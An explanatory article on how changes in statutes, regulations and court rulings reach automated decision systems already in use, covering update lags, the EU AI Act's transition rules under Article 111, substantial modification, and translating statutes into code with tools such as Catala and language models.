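# How changes in law reach AI systems already in deployment

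## The path from a legal change to a changed system

Governments and companies use software to apply the law. A program at a benefits agency compares an applicant's income with a legal limit, payroll software calculates how much tax an employer must withhold, and a chatbot tells a tenant whether an email counts as a valid objection to an eviction. When a legislature or court changes one of these rules, the software keeps applying the old rule to new cases until someone notices the change, works out what it requires and alters the system.

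A deployed system here means any automated system that already makes or shapes real decisions. It may run on rules that programmers wrote by hand, a model that learned its behaviour from data, or both. A legal rule's effective date is the day it begins to govern conduct or decisions, and the lag is the time between that date and the day the deployed system stops acting on the old rule. An update that a supplier has shipped but an agency has not installed does not shorten the lag. If nobody makes the change, as happened with automated benefit cancellations in Australia, the lag continues indefinitely.

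### How the law changes

A US federal statute (a law passed by Congress) takes effect on the day it is enacted unless its text sets another date. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022) gives examples of such dates: 60 days after enactment, tax years that begin after a certain day, or the moment when the President certifies that some outside condition holds. The last is awkward for programmers because it gives them no calendar date to plan around. US states have their own defaults. Duke Law's *New Laws in the New Year* (2025) gives 1 January as the general date in California, Oregon and Illinois, and lists 1 August, 1 October and 60 to 90 days after enactment among the common choices elsewhere.

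A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under powers granted by the legislature. US agencies must generally publish a final regulation at least 30 days before it takes effect, and "major" rules, those with large economic effects, usually have to wait 60 days. The 60-day wait starts when the rule is published or when both houses of Congress have received it, whichever is later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 462 major rules from January 2021 to January 2025. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that agencies had published an effective date inconsistent with the required wait for 119 of them. The statutory delay generally overrides the published date, but the official code of regulations generally changes on the published date. A programmer who relies on the official record can therefore switch a system to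 the new rule too early.

Agencies issue guidance to tell the public how they interpret the law or plan to use their powers. Guidance lacks the force of law, but people who build software for regulated firms may still feel pressure to follow it. Agencies can revise it quickly because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains, it requires neither public consultation nor a waiting period.

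A court ruling settles what a rule means, and it often applies retroactively. Interpretations by the EU's Court of Justice normally apply from the day the rule came into force (Cecchetti, 2023, *The Scope Ratione Temporis of the Interpretative Rulings of the ECJ*). The US Supreme Court required something similar for pending cases in *Harper v. Virginia Dept. of Taxation* (1993).

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and it takes effect when the court specifies, often immediately. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025, a federal injunction against the government may generally reach no further than the parties to the case need. A benefits program might then have to apply one rule to the plaintiffs and another to everyone else, which it can do only if someone gives it a way to tell them apart. Injunctions can also end, so an agency that switches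 a rule off may have to switch it back on. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) followed 34 nationwide injunctions from the months before that decision and found 14 still in effect a year after it.

### Law the system applies and law that governs the system

All of these events can change two kinds of law. One is law the system applies, such as a benefit threshold or a tax rate. The other is law that governs the system itself, such as a duty to explain a credit score or a ban on some automated practice. When a tax rate changes, the tax program needs only a new number. A new duty to explain decisions may require a feature that the program never had, and a ban may require switching the program off.

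An engineer's change to an AI system can raise a legal question even when it has no legal purpose. When a public agency retrains a model that helps to decide cases, the new version may weigh different factors and reach different outcomes, even though no legislature has changed the statute. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that if such an update materially alters the standard that people face, the agency has amended its rule and should follow the legal procedure for doing so. Under this proposal for US administrative law, minor adjustments would be exempt, because requiring the full procedure for each one would keep the technology from changing.

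### Four places where a system holds law

What it takes to update a system depends mostly on where the law sits inside it.

Hand-coded rules are legal conditions that programmers have written as explicit instructions, such as "if income exceeds this amount, refuse". To change one, a programmer has to find every line that depends on the old rule, rewrite it, and test and install the result. This can be slow on an old system. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes how the French tax authority turns a tax code of about 3,500 pages into a bill for each taxpayer, using a program in a custom language that dates from 1990. When researchers and the tax authority set out to modernise the system, the researchers first had to reverse-engineer the language. In the United States, *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and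 colleagues, 2025) reports that tax software is usually updated by studying the code manually and having experts read the amendments, which it describes as time-consuming and error-prone.

Some programs, such as OpenFisca, an open-source tool for writing tax and benefit law as code, keep the numbers apart from the logic in a table of parameters. OpenFisca's documentation gives the example of a flat tax on salaries with a rate of 20% from January 2015, 25% from January 2016 and 30% from January 2017. Each rate is a dated entry in a file, and the formula looks up the entry in force in the period it is calculating. When the rate changes, a programmer adds a new entry and keeps the old ones, so the program can still calculate a 2016 bill correctly. Parameter tables simplify only the changes that the original designers expected. If the legislature exempted the first 1,000 of salary from the tax,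 a programmer would have to write a second formula with its own start date, because no change to the rate could express the exemption.

A trained model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. No single weight contains the income limit, so developers can't update it by editing one line. The training material also contains much outdated law. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared the statutes cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the text in force in September 2026 and found that 50.7% of the decisions cited law that had since changed.

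An engineer can put a new rule into a model's weights in a few ways, but each has serious drawbacks. Retraining a large language model on all its data plus the new facts is prohibitively expensive, according to *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025), while further training on the new facts alone makes the model lose much of what it knew. Engineers can also edit particular facts in the weights, but *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any such edit will disturb other knowledge in the model. The old fact may also survive the edit. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites an experiment in which masking less than a tenth of the edited weights undid more than 70% of the edits tested.

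AI systems can also get a changed law wrong years after the change became public. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 legal problems. They scored between 80% and 100% on two sets covering the older rules of contract. They scored 50%, 60% and 70% on the ten problems about specific relief, a remedy that India's parliament had reformed about eight years earlier, in 2018. Ten problems is a very small sample.

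The last place is the text that a language model receives as it works, either as standing instructions or through retrieval, where software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. This avoids the problem of knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which a model's training data contain nothing. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, give the example of STARA, a research assistant that works from retrieved statutes, so its operators need only update the collection of statutes rather than retrain the model. Someone still has to remove or date the superseded text, and the model has to follow the text it is given even where it learned something different in training.

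Hand-coded programs and parameter tables belong in an account of AI, even though many definitions exclude them, partly because the person affected cannot tell the difference. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) examines a program that screens families for benefits in Pennsylvania, where a coding error, like a bad prediction, can deny a qualified family support. Trained models also rarely work alone. For example, a credit model produces a score, and a hand-coded cut-off may turn that score into a refusal. AI has also begun to write this kind of code. *Law And Order* (2026) presents a system that drafts code from US tax forms and their instructions, runs it, checks the results and repairs the errors in a loop.

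### Seven steps

A legal change has to pass through roughly the same stages for any kind of system. The stages overlap in practice, and when a test fails, the people making the change often have to consult the lawyers again.

1. Notice. Someone responsible for the system learns that the law has changed and from what date. This fails when the news reaches a legal department that has no idea which programs depend on the rule.

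2. Interpretation. Lawyers or policy staff decide what the new text requires and whom it covers, including whether a transition provision (a clause on how the new law treats things that already exist) spares older cases. In US statutes, as Killion notes, "shall" generally introduces a requirement while "may" can leave room for discretion. A team that reads "may refuse" as "must refuse" will automate a judgement that the law left to an official.

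3. Specification. Staff turn that reading into exact conditions for programmers: which income counts, over what period, and whether a person exactly at the limit qualifies. OECD (2022) work on official rules traces gaps between what a policy intended and what an agency carries out to the ordinary language in which governments write them. A specification that leaves out the person exactly at the limit leaves the programmer to guess.

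4. Change. An engineer edits the code, adds a parameter, retrains the model or replaces the text. The typical failure is a second copy of the old rule somewhere else in the system.

5. Testing. The team checks that the new version gives lawful answers, which is harder than it sounds because someone first has to know the right answer. For tax returns that takes legal and accounting expertise, case by case. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues get round this by comparing pairs of invented taxpayers. A blind taxpayer, for instance, should never do worse than an otherwise identical sighted one, and a program that breaks this relation has a fault even if nobody knows either person's correct bill. Testing fails when the test cases themselves still contain the old law, since a wrong program then passes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the same need for AI models: developers will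 have to keep updating the tests as the law moves.

6. Release. The new version goes into use, ideally on the effective date. It can fail by reaching some offices and not others, so that two people with the same facts get different answers on the same day.

7. Remediation. The organisation finds the decisions that the system made during the lag and corrects them. If it kept no record of the facts behind each decision, it may be unable to find the people it owes.

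The lag runs from the date the legal change takes effect, whether or not anyone has noticed it, until release is complete. An organisation that completes the first six steps before that date has no lag and nothing to remedy. Lawmakers sometimes leave time for this. When the British government announced in March 2022 that it would raise the threshold for National Insurance, a payroll tax, it delayed the rise until July so that employers and payroll software companies could update and test their systems.

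How long a system takes to reflect a legal change depends heavily on the age of its software. Tetlow reported in *IT constraints can shape policy design* (2022) that Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, ran on a modern system that could take a new rate very quickly. The decades-old systems behind earlier benefits needed a few months' notice, and officials would have struggled to adjust the state pension more than once a year. The Institute for Government (2026) has since found that the benefits Universal Credit replaces are almost closed, but Tetlow expected the state pension to stay on dated software.

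### An invented example

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to people who earn no more than 2,000 a month. On 1 July the limit rises to 2,200, but the agency updates its system 90 days later, on 29 September. The system makes 200 decisions a day, and 5% of applicants earn more than the old limit but no more than the new one. The figures are made up. Each day the system wrongly refuses 10 people, and over the lag it makes

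90 days × 200 decisions × 0.05 = 900 wrong decisions.

The other 17,100 decisions are correct, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see 95% and might not worry, even though all the errors fall on the same narrow group. The 900 errors don't count people who read the old limit on the agency's website and never applied. If the limit had fallen instead, the agency would have paid people it should have refused.

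If the limit is in hand-coded rules, a programmer has to find every place where the number 2,000 appears. These may include the eligibility check, the online screening tool and the template for refusal letters. If the programmer corrects the eligibility check but forgets the screening tool, the system will approve people at 2,100 while the screening tool still lists them as ineligible.

With a dated parameter table, a clerk could enter 2,200 in June with a start date of 1 July, and the program would switch over automatically. Even if the clerk doesn't enter it until 29 September, with the same start date, the agency can rerun the stored applications from the past 90 days to find the 900 whose results change.

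A trained model would be the hardest to repair. If it learned from years of past approvals and refusals, it would have learned a limit somewhere around 2,000, probably without a sharp cutoff, so the number of wrong decisions might not be exactly 900. Retraining it on decisions from July and August would make the problem worse, because those decisions followed the old limit. The agency would have to correct the labels in its training data before retraining, or replace the model's income test with a hand-coded check.

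If a language model works from a policy manual, someone can make the change in minutes by replacing a page. But if the old manual stays in the collection, retrieval may return either version. The model may also give the old limit of 2,000 that it learned in training, even when it has retrieved the right page. Before release, the agency could test the system on a batch of invented applicants who earn 2,100 and count how many it still refuses.

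## When a new rule binds a system already in use

When a legislature raises a benefit threshold, the new figure applies to every decision made from its effective date, however old the software is. Law that regulates the system itself is harder to apply to an existing system because it often covers how developers built the system, including which data they trained it on, what records they kept, and whether they tested it for bias. A company can't easily meet such requirements for a product it finished five years ago.

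Legislators can treat systems already in use in four ways. They can apply the new rule to every system at once, or give existing systems extra time to comply. They can exempt whatever is already on the market, as the EU's new Product Liability Directive does for products sold up to 9 December 2026. Or they can exempt an existing system only until someone modifies it. The EU's AI Act combines several of these methods, mostly in Article 111.

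### The AI Act and its new dates

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. The bans came first, and they apply to systems already in use as well as new ones. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, eight of which became illegal in February 2025. Those eight include social scoring and emotion recognition at work, so an employer who had run an emotion-recognition tool for years generally had to switch it off. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

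The heaviest continuing duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, and others because they are safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must document it, manage its risks and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties mostly concern trained models, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, including most hand-coded benefit and tax software. The exclusion isn't entirely clear-cut, since an official list of AI types that the EU added in 2026 includes expert systems, which reason from stored rules.

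Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how providers should comply were late, and so were the national authorities responsible for enforcement. The European Commission proposed starting the duties only once standards and guidance were available. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the adopted text, which rewrote one paragraph of Article 111 and added another.

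### Article 111, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 covers AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, asylum and justice, such as the Schengen Information System. Components in use before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. The Omnibus did not change this rule.

Paragraph 2 covers all other high-risk systems. The 2024 text exempted systems on the market before 2 August 2026 unless their design changed significantly on or after that date. The Omnibus moved the cut-off to the day the high-risk duties begin, which is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for safety parts of regulated products. A hiring system launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old text but is now exempt.

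Systems meant for public authorities get only a postponement. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system doesn't change. The Omnibus moved the cut-off but kept that date, so for listed uses the gap between them has shrunk from four years to two years and eight months.

According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the private exemption also covers some units sold after the cut-off. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a system before that date, it may go on selling units of the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor could therefore sell a CV-ranking program to a single shop in November 2027 and supply identical copies to other employers in 2035. A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create rules, so a court could read the exemption more narrowly.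 The concept of a "unit" comes from the regulation of physical products and is hard to apply to an online service that its vendor changes every week.

Paragraph 3 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to meet duties such as documenting the model and summarising its training content, but only for models released before 2 August 2025.

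Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The new paragraph 4 gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has now passed. Newer systems had to comply from launch. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for breaking the ban that also took effect on 2 December is €35 million or 7%.

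| System already on the market | Cut-off in the 2024 text | Cut-off in December 2026 | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI components of large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Same | 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk by use, private sector | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No deadline unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk as a safety part of a product, private sector | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | No deadline unless the design changes significantly |
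| High-risk, for public authorities | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same | 2 August 2027 |
| Generative systems (marking of output) | None | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The marking rule has already changed products in use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude. But providers had to start work before they knew exactly what the rule required. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission published its guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the duty began for new systems. On 2 December, officials were still drafting common technical standards for the marks, according to the Chinese news report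 *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

### What counts as a significant change

The private exemption depends on the phrase "significant changes in their designs", which Article 111 doesn't define. *Recital 177* treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act does define. A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Under the same recital, changes that result from a system's continued learning in use don't count if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them.

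This definition fits exempt systems badly because they never went through a conformity assessment under the AI Act, so there is no list of planned changes to compare an update with. EU guidance on product rules offers a rough substitute. As CERRE summarises it, a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard, raises the level of risk or takes the product outside its original risk assessment.

CERRE applies the definition to a program that ranks job applicants for a retailer. Its series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow reading of the definition. The examples are still useful whichever reading one prefers.

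The retailer regularly retrains the program on the latest twelve months of applications. This looks like maintenance because the kind of data and the purpose haven't changed, and CERRE thinks routine changes should generally not count as substantial modifications. But retraining can make the model less accurate for one group of applicants than for another, which bears directly on the high-risk requirements. The case for a substantial modification is much stronger if the retailer also adds attendance records and video interviews and starts using the program for internal promotions.

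**A new system prompt.** Rewording a language model's system prompt, its standing instructions, to make its summaries politer has no legal significance. But CERRE lists prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can alter a system's risks. A prompt can also give a system a new purpose. If a company uses a prompt template to make a general chatbot rank CVs, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it never changed the model's weights.

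The retailer uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people now get interviews. CERRE leaves this case open. The answer probably depends on how much the score is lowered and whether the change affects some groups more than others.

A threshold set by law should be an easier case. Suppose an agency uses a trained model alongside a hand-coded income limit, and raises the limit from 2,000 to 2,200 because the legislature did. The system's purpose is the same and the change gives no reason to doubt its compliance, so the update shouldn't end the exemption. If it did, the agency would have a reason to keep applying the old limit.

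Testing each system separately can miss a change. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each passing results to the next. The first scores patients' risk before surgery. Its vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But a ward alarm later in the chain sets its sensitivity by those scores, and may now work worse even though nobody has altered it.

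When a change counts as significant, the system needs a new conformity assessment, and whoever made the change becomes its provider. A retailer that alters a program it bought can therefore take on duties it never expected. EU product guidance reduces the cost by letting providers reuse old tests for parts the change doesn't affect. The provider of an exempt system may have no suitable tests to reuse, so the first significant change could be the most expensive.

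### When a court changes the rule

Court rulings rarely come with a transition provision. In legal theory, a court declares what the law already was, so its ruling can mean that past decisions were unlawful even though everyone thought them correct at the time.

In 1989 the US Supreme Court held, in a case from Michigan, that a state couldn't tax the pensions of retired federal employees while exempting the pensions of its own retired employees. Virginia, which had a similar tax, changed its law but refused to refund what it had already collected, and federal retirees sued. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Court held that once it has applied a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in every case still open on direct review, including to events that happened before the ruling. It left the choice of remedy to Virginia's courts,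 which later ordered refunds.

In *Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council* (1998), a bank tried to recover money it had paid to British local councils under interest-rate swaps, contracts that a court had since ruled the councils had no power to make. English law barred people from recovering money they had paid because of a mistake about the law. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, abolished that bar. By three to two, it also held that the bank had been mistaken when it paid, even if it had followed a settled understanding of the law. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting, thought a person who relied on the law as it then stood had made no mistake.

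Neither case involved software, but the same reasoning applies to a program's decisions. A retroactive ruling can make a rule effective from a date before the program was written. An organisation that updates its system on the day of the judgment may still have a lag of several years, which good preparation could not have prevented. The organisation won't have to reopen every affected decision, since *Harper* covers only open cases and most legal systems set time limits on claims. In *Kleinwort*, though, the mistake mattered because it could extend the time limit by starting the period only when the bank discovered the mistake or could reasonably have discovered it.

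Courts sometimes delay the effect of their rulings. An EU directive had required since 2007 that insurers give men and women the same prices and benefits in new contracts, with an exception that let member states permit differences where actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exception. On 1 March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that an exception with no end date was incompatible with equal treatment, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. The Court took that date from the directive, which had scheduled a review of the exception for then.

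Insurers thus had almost 22 months to change pricing systems that rested on statistical models of past claims. Deleting the field for sex was not enough, because a model without it may give more weight to correlated facts, such as the size of a car's engine. Insurers needed to know whether that was allowed. The Commission's guidelines of December 2011 permitted such factors if they genuinely affected the risk. They also limited the ban to new contracts from the December 2012 date, so existing policies could keep their prices.

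The delay spared insurers from refunding years of premiums. Customers went on paying sex-based prices for almost two years after the Court had found the exception incompatible with equal treatment, and they could not use the ruling to claim the difference. Some delay was reasonable, since insurers could hardly have repriced every product overnight. But a delay is at the Court's discretion and cannot be counted on. The Court did not delay the effect of its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

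### Should existing systems be exempt?

The case for an exemption rests on reliance and cost. Providers built their products, and customers bought them, under the law as it stood. Recital 177 also mentions legal certainty, time to adapt and the continued use of existing systems. Some of the Act's requirements are hard to meet once a system has been built. For example, a provider that kept no proper record of its training data may have to build a new model to satisfy the rules on data quality. If it decides the product isn't worth the expense, its customers lose a tool that may have worked well.

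The main objection to a cut-off date is that it rewards providers for releasing a system early, before they have met the new standards. Under the one-unit rule, a single sale is enough. The provider then has a reason to avoid significant improvements, including those that would make the system fairer, because they would trigger the full set of duties. Competitors with newer systems have to pay for compliance when the older system's provider does not, and people judged by the older system get less protection.

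Since the 1970s, US air pollution law has held new power plants to strict standards while exempting many existing ones until their owners modified them. Owners kept old coal plants running for decades and fought the government in court over whether large repairs counted as modifications.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that software becomes outdated much faster than a power plant. A vendor that froze a language model in 2027 would soon lose customers to vendors with better models, so most exempt systems will change and come under the Act anyway. This argument is persuasive for products in a competitive market, but weaker for something like a bank's credit model. Such a model may be used for many years without attracting much attention, and the people it assesses can't choose a different one.

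A broad definition of substantial modification would bring more old systems under the new rule, but it would make providers more reluctant to improve them. CERRE therefore wants the definition to exclude routine updates. It suggests that regulators could check periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. That would stop a provider from rebuilding a system piece by piece while keeping its exemption, but a provider that never updates its system would still be exempt.

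A final deadline would stop private high-risk systems from avoiding the duties indefinitely. Article 111 already sets deadlines for public authorities, EU databases, general-purpose models and generative systems. Reliance and cost are good reasons to give providers time, but not to exempt them forever. The best argument against a deadline is that some systems could never comply, so it would amount to a ban. But if a system decides who gets a job or a loan, the provider's inability to show that its data were sound seems a poor reason to leave it running.

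This question now covers more systems, because the Omnibus added 16 months' worth of new hiring and credit systems and two years' worth of new product-safety systems to the exempt group. Critics who think the Act is too strict are also unhappy. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU mostly gained time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

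## Translating a legal rule into code

A program has to return an answer for everyone who applies. A programmer who translates a statute into hand-coded rules therefore has to settle in advance many hard questions that a legislature can leave to the courts, including some that don't look like legal questions.

Suppose the benefit from the earlier example rests on two sentences:

> Section 1. A person is entitled to the benefit for any month in which their income is no more than 2,000.
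>
> Section 2. A full-time student is not entitled unless the student cares for a child.

### What the text leaves open

An applicant earns 461.55 a week. If the programmer multiplies by 52 and divides by 12, her monthly income is 2,000.05 and she does not qualify. If the programmer rounds the result to the nearest whole number, she qualifies. If the program adds up the wages she received in each month, her income is 1,846.20 in a month with four paydays and 2,307.75 in a month with five, so she qualifies for about eight months of the year. Section 1 is consistent with all three methods.

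Section 2 is no easier to translate. It is unclear whether a father who has his daughter every other weekend "cares for a child", or whether a woman who enrols on 15 September counts as a student for September. If the program treats a blank answer about children as "no", it will refuse student parents who overlooked the question.

Sometimes another legal text settles what a statute leaves unclear. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) works through Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people exclude profit from the sale of their main home if they owned and used it for at least two of the previous five years. A regulation sets a year at 365 days for this purpose, so "2 years" means 730 days. The paper's programming language for statutes, also called Catala, has no built-in length for a year, so the programmer has to look up the length or choose one. Section 121 also leaves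 it implicit that the periods of ownership and use need not overlap.

### The same rule in two forms

Many programmers would write the invented benefit as nested if-then statements:

```
if student:
    if cares_for_child:
        if income <= 2000: pay
        else: refuse
    else: refuse
else:
    if income <= 2000: pay
    else: refuse
```

This code gives the right answers, but its structure no longer follows the statute. The exception comes first, the general rule is at the bottom, and the limit appears twice. A lawyer checking it would have to work out which part of the statute each line came from.

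Default logic lets code keep the statute's order. A default is a conclusion that holds under some condition unless an exception applies. In Catala, the program uses the default's conclusion if the condition is met and no exception applies. If exactly one exception applies, its conclusion replaces the default's. If two or more apply and nobody has ranked them, the program stops with an error.

In a simplified form of Catala, the benefit looks like this:

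```
# Section 1
definition income_limit equals 2000
definition entitled equals income <= income_limit

# Section 2
exception definition entitled
  under condition student and not cares_for_child
  consequence equals false
```

The programmer can paste each section of the law above the code that carries it out. Merigoux and colleagues designed the wording with lawyers and recommend that a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. When they coded French family benefits this way, they found a bug in the official software.

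Stopping on a conflict is useful because statutes often contain exceptions that nobody has ranked. Suppose the benefit had a Section 3, under which anyone who left foster care in the past year is entitled to it whatever their income. A childless student who has just left foster care would fall under both exceptions, which give opposite answers. In the nested version, whichever test the programmer put first would decide the result, and perhaps nobody would notice the conflict. The Catala program would stop until someone ranked the two sections.

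A lawyer must still work out the ranking, and the error appears only when the program processes such a case. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that automatically generates test cases, which can expose a conflict before a real applicant's case does.

### Adding an amendment

Now the legislature passes an amending clause: "For months beginning on or after 1 July 2027, the limit in Section 1 is 2,200." In the nested version, the programmer has to change two lines:

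```
if student:
    if cares_for_child:
        if income <= (2200 if month >= July 2027 else 2000): pay   # changed
        else: refuse
    else: refuse
else:
    if income <= (2200 if month >= July 2027 else 2000): pay       # changed
    else: refuse
```

A programmer who corrects only the second of these will fix the system for most applicants, but student parents earning between 2,000 and 2,200 will keep being refused. Because there are few of them, it may take a long time for anyone to notice.

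In the Catala version, the programmer adds one block and leaves the existing lines alone:

```
# Amending clause
exception definition income_limit
  under condition month >= July 2027
  consequence equals 2200
```

Both versions keep the old limit for past months, as a dated parameter table would. If someone who earned 2,100 in May 2027 claims in August for that month, or appeals years later, the claim should still be refused. Code that replaced 2,000 with 2,200 would pay it by mistake, and so would code that kept both limits but checked today's date instead of the month the claim is for.

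The comparison slightly overstates Catala's advantage. A careful programmer would have stored the limit once under a name, or used a dated parameter table, and would also have had only one place to change. Catala's advantage is greater when an amendment adds a new exception, which a parameter table can't express. Catala code also needs some upkeep. If the limit rises again to 2,300 in July 2028, both amending exceptions will apply in August 2028 and the program will stop, unless the programmer gives the first one an end date or makes the second an exception to it.

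Amendments are harder to code when a transition provision keeps the old law in force for some people or firms. In 2015 South Korea changed its test for which firms count as small or medium-sized, replacing limits on employees and capital with limits on revenue. A clause at the end of the amending decree, which a programmer who coded only the main text would have missed, let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018.

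In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) coded the Korean rules by hand, with and without the transition provision, and compared the results with the status that listed companies had disclosed in their annual reports, covering 10,901 company-years. Including the provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. The remaining disagreement may include mistakes by the companies as well as errors in the code.

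The clause is also ambiguous about whether these firms get a further three-year grace period after March 2018. Bae's code gave them none, and the disclosures supported that reading in 130 of the 189 company-years where the two readings gave different answers. Many companies still seem to have applied the other reading.

### Errors in practice

Colorado's benefits system, which ran on hand-coded rules, decided claims for food stamps and for Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) used release notes recording corrections to the system's code to report that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. The system denied Medicaid to some women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. It refused food stamps to people with past drug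 problems, contrary to state law. It also wrongly gave food stamps to college students who didn't work the required 20 hours a week.

The faults had a large effect on claims, although the share of rules that were wrong can't be worked out from a count of faults. Citron cites a state audit that found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. Repairs were slow even after the faults became public. A newspaper described the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and the correction appears in the release notes for March 2007. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the errors while they waited for fixes.

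Colorado's release notes show what went wrong but not how the errors arose. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, recorded 15 small teams as they turned part of the US bankruptcy code into an advice tool. The provision lists debts that bankruptcy doesn't cancel, including those from fraud, child support and student loans. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student.

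Only two of the 15 tools handled the three kinds of debt correctly. Some showed no further questions once a user reported owing child support, so they never covered student loans. Several teams without a lawyer thought debtors could escape fraud debts by taking out a student loan, and built that into their tools.

Adding a law student barely helped, as one of the six mixed teams got the structure right, compared with one of the nine others. The law students mostly understood the provision, but their written instructions often failed to say what should happen after a particular answer, so the programmers guessed. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. The successful pair kept explaining their work to each other until the law student was writing instructions close to code. The participants were students who worked for less than five hours, so the results apply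 more to hackathons and small charities than to an established tax software company.

Experiments also suggest that people coding the same law often produce different rules. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports an experiment in which two groups of four law students in Bangladesh coded the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. When the groups worked independently, their rules matched 18% of the time, or 37.5% counting rules that differed in wording but meant the same. With training and monitoring, their rules for other sections matched 87% of the time, even without counting differently worded equivalents. The monitoring may have steered both groups towards the researchers' own answers.

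The study compares these results with an earlier Australian experiment, in which three legally trained coders worked on much of the same text. When they worked alone, none of their rules matched. After they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, 1% of their rules for a second set of provisions matched. Once the researchers had tidied the code, the figures rose to 17% for the first set and 39% for the second. Much of the disagreement was about style, since programmers can write the same logic in several ways, but some was about law. For example, one coder left out the obligation in the word "shall".

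### Language models as encoders

Language models can now write much of this code. *Law And Order* tested several models on the US tax forms for 2025, running their code on tax returns that accountants had prepared separately. The table gives the share of returns that the code got entirely right, both when the model wrote it in one pass and after the model had run and revised it.

| Model | One pass | After revision |
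|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% |

Small mistakes spread through a long calculation, so Claude Opus 5.5's first attempt got 89% of individual boxes right but only about half of the returns. The researchers' own repair method traces each error to one box and rewrites only that box's code. It also brought GPT-6 to 100%, but did worse than ordinary revision for Kimi K3 and both Claude models.

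The best models achieved excellent results, but the task was unusually favourable. The tax authority had already turned the statute into step-by-step instructions, so most of the interpretation was done. The repair method also relied on worked returns with known answers, which nobody has on the day an amendment passes.

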